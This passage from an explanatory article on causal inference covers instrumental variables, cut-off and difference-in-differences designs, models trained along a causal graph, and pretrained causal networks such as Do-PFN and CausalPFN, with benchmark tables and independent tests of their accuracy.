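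This is the average effect for customers who use the feature only because of the email, if the email puts nobody off using it. It may not apply to those who would have used it anyway. The calculation assumes that the email affects renewal only through use of the feature. If the email also reminds people to renew, and this alone raises renewals by 1 point, the true effect is 3/20, or 15 points. Such errors are larger when the email has little effect on feature use, because the calculation divides by that effect. Chernozhukov and colleagues give versions of double machine learning for instruments, in which flexible models adjust for other variables.

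Other designs use variation that arises without a lottery:

| Design | Example | What the analyst compares | What the data cannot confirm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cut-off | Customers with revenue above $5,000 a month qualify for a discount | Customers just above and just below $5,000 | Nothing else that affects renewal changes at $5,000 |
| Difference-in-differences | A feature launches in one region before another | The change in renewals in each region | Without the launch, both regions would have changed equally |

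An analyst can partly test these assumptions. An unusually large number of customers just above $5,000 suggests that some adjusted their revenue to qualify, and different trends before the launch cast doubt on the second design. But passing these tests does not prove the assumptions. The cut-off design estimates the effect only for customers near the cut-off.

### Training along a causal graph

An analyst who wants to answer many what-if questions can build a causal graph into the models. The energy study discussed earlier, *A Step Towards Inherently Interpretable Causal Machine Learning Models For Decision Support*, also trained a separate model for every variable that has causes in the graph, using only its direct causes as features. The model for energy use therefore excluded the number of workers. To predict what would happen with a batch size of 300, the study set the size to 300 and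 recalculated every downstream variable before predicting energy use.

| Model | What-if error, all features | What-if error, causal graph |
|---|---|---|
| Symbolic regression | 42.4% | 0.3% |
| GAM | 10.2% | 0.4% |
| Neural network | 42.3% | 0.6% |
| Random forest | 8.7% | 0.7% |
| Boosted trees | 11.5% | 0.7% |
| Linear regression | 41.5% | 6.2% |

The neural network that followed the graph answered the what-if question far better, but its error on test data was 12.6%, compared with 2.0% for the version that did not follow the graph. An analyst who looked only at test data would have rejected the version that followed the graph.

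The improvement was much smaller on four benchmark data sets. The best graph-based model had a typical what-if error of 104%, compared with 112% for the best model with all features. Predicting zero every time on the study's normalised scale would give an error of 100%, so neither approach was useful there. The models also used the true graph, and the study did not test what happens when the graph is wrong. The study acknowledges that, in practice, nobody can fully verify a causal graph from data.

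### Networks pretrained on simulated interventions

A recent approach is to train one network in advance to estimate causal effects in data sets it has never seen. Such a network is a type of prior-data fitted network (PFN), which takes a whole data set as input and makes predictions about it without further training.

*Do-PFN* (Robertson, Reuter and colleagues, 2025) trained such a network on millions of simulated causal systems. For each system, a program drew a random causal graph and random equations, then used them to generate both an observational data set and the outcomes of interventions. The network learned to predict these outcomes from the observational data, without seeing the graph.

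In tests on six kinds of causal graph, with 100 simulated data sets for each, Do-PFN estimated effects more accurately than common methods, including double machine learning, and about as well as methods that were given the true graph. A version of the network trained to predict ordinary outcomes was worse at predicting the results of interventions, so training on simulated interventions improved those predictions.

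Pretraining cannot supply information that the data lack. The two schools in the first section have identical data on hours and grades, but raising grades to 80 results in an average of 10 hours of study in one and 11.6 in the other. If a network were trained equally on both kinds of school, its best single estimate would be 10.8 hours, which is wrong for both. A good network's output would at least indicate the uncertainty. Robertson and colleagues found that Do-PFN's predictions were suitably spread out when a hidden confounder made the effect impossible to determine. They caution that its performance depends on how well the simulated systems match real ones, and that most of their tests used synthetic data.

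Balazadeh, Kamkari and colleagues (2025), in *CausalPFN*, avoided such ambiguous cases by training their network only on data without hidden confounding, where the chance of treatment depended only on recorded features. They compared the network with 12 other methods on 310 benchmark data sets. For estimating effects that vary between cases, CausalPFN had the best average rank, 2.3, compared with 8.8 for a causal forest. For estimating average effects, it did about as well as two much simpler methods.

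Its intervals were far too narrow on kinds of data absent from training, although recalibration fixed this in the researchers' own tests. *Frequentist Consistency of Prior-Data Fitted Networks for Causal Inference* (2026) explains that the training simulations act as prior beliefs about how data arise, and that these beliefs can introduce confounding bias if they differ from the true process. According to *Joint Learning of Factual and Counterfactual Worlds for Causal Prior-data Fitted Networks* (2026), existing networks of this kind differ mainly in which causal structures their training data include. The user therefore has to judge whether those structures fit the problem.

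### Independent tests of the pretrained networks

In *Prior-Data Fitted Networks for Causal Inference*, Mourao, Hajage and colleagues (2026) tested CausalPFN on simulated patients modelled on two real medical data sets. All the confounders were available, so the network's main assumption held. With 1,000 patients, its 95% intervals contained the true average effect 54% of the time in one scenario and 68% in the other. The intervals from boosted trees with ordinary back-door adjustment contained it 95% and 93% of the time.

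In the first result, the coverage of CausalPFN's intervals fell from 76% with 200 patients to 54% with 1,000. This happened because the intervals became narrower with more data, while the estimate was still off by about 3 percentage points on average at every sample size.

Mourao and colleagues also tested TabPFN, a pretrained network for ordinary prediction. When they used it to predict the outcome from treatment and confounders together, the estimated effects were badly biased. Such bias is known to arise when a model gives too little weight to the treatment, which pulls the estimate towards zero. The errors were much smaller when they used TabPFN to predict who gets treatment and then used those predictions to weight the patients.

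*What You Observe Determines How You Identify Causal Effects* (Jung, Seo and colleagues, 2026) compared CausalPFN, Do-PFN and a third pretrained causal network, CausalFM, in 40 simulated systems. Each system had four versions, in which the methods received either the confounder itself or, in its place, a mediator, an instrument, or two noisy proxies for the confounder. The true effects were the same in every version, and each version contained enough information to recover them under the right assumptions. CausalFM did best with instruments, while TabPFN combined with an explicit causal formula did best in the other three versions.

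They also changed the systems in ways that should have affected the estimates predictably. When they reversed the confounder's influence on the outcome, the true effects stayed the same, but CausalPFN's estimates shifted considerably. When they doubled the true effects, Do-PFN's estimates tracked the change poorly.

Performance also varied widely between data sets. The next table shows the mean squared error of the estimated effects on two benchmarks with simulated outcomes and on real data from an HIV trial. For the trial, Jung and colleagues used a blood measurement taken before treatment as the outcome, so the true effect was zero for everyone.

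| Method | ACIC 2016 | Job training (millions) | HIV trial |
|---|---|---|---|
| CausalPFN | 3.24 | 44 | 0.015 |
| Do-PFN | 31.48 | 373 | 0.020 |
| CausalFM | 23.56 | 423 | 0.005 |
| Causal forest | 8.30 | 439 | 0.016 |
| TabPFN, one outcome model | 1.25 | 415 | 0.001 |
| TabPFN, with a treatment model added | 1.17 | 43 | 0.016 |

TabPFN with a single outcome model did best on the HIV trial but badly on job training. This fits the bias towards zero that Mourao and colleagues describe, which helps when the true effect is zero. A check where the true effect is zero can reveal that a method finds false effects, but not that it misses real ones.

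Another limitation of the job-training benchmark, noted in *Causal Foundation Models* (2026), is that it contains no hidden confounding, because its simulated outcomes depend only on recorded features. A good score therefore does not show that a method would cope with a missing confounder. When Jung and colleagues hid a confounder in separate tests, the errors of most methods rose markedly.
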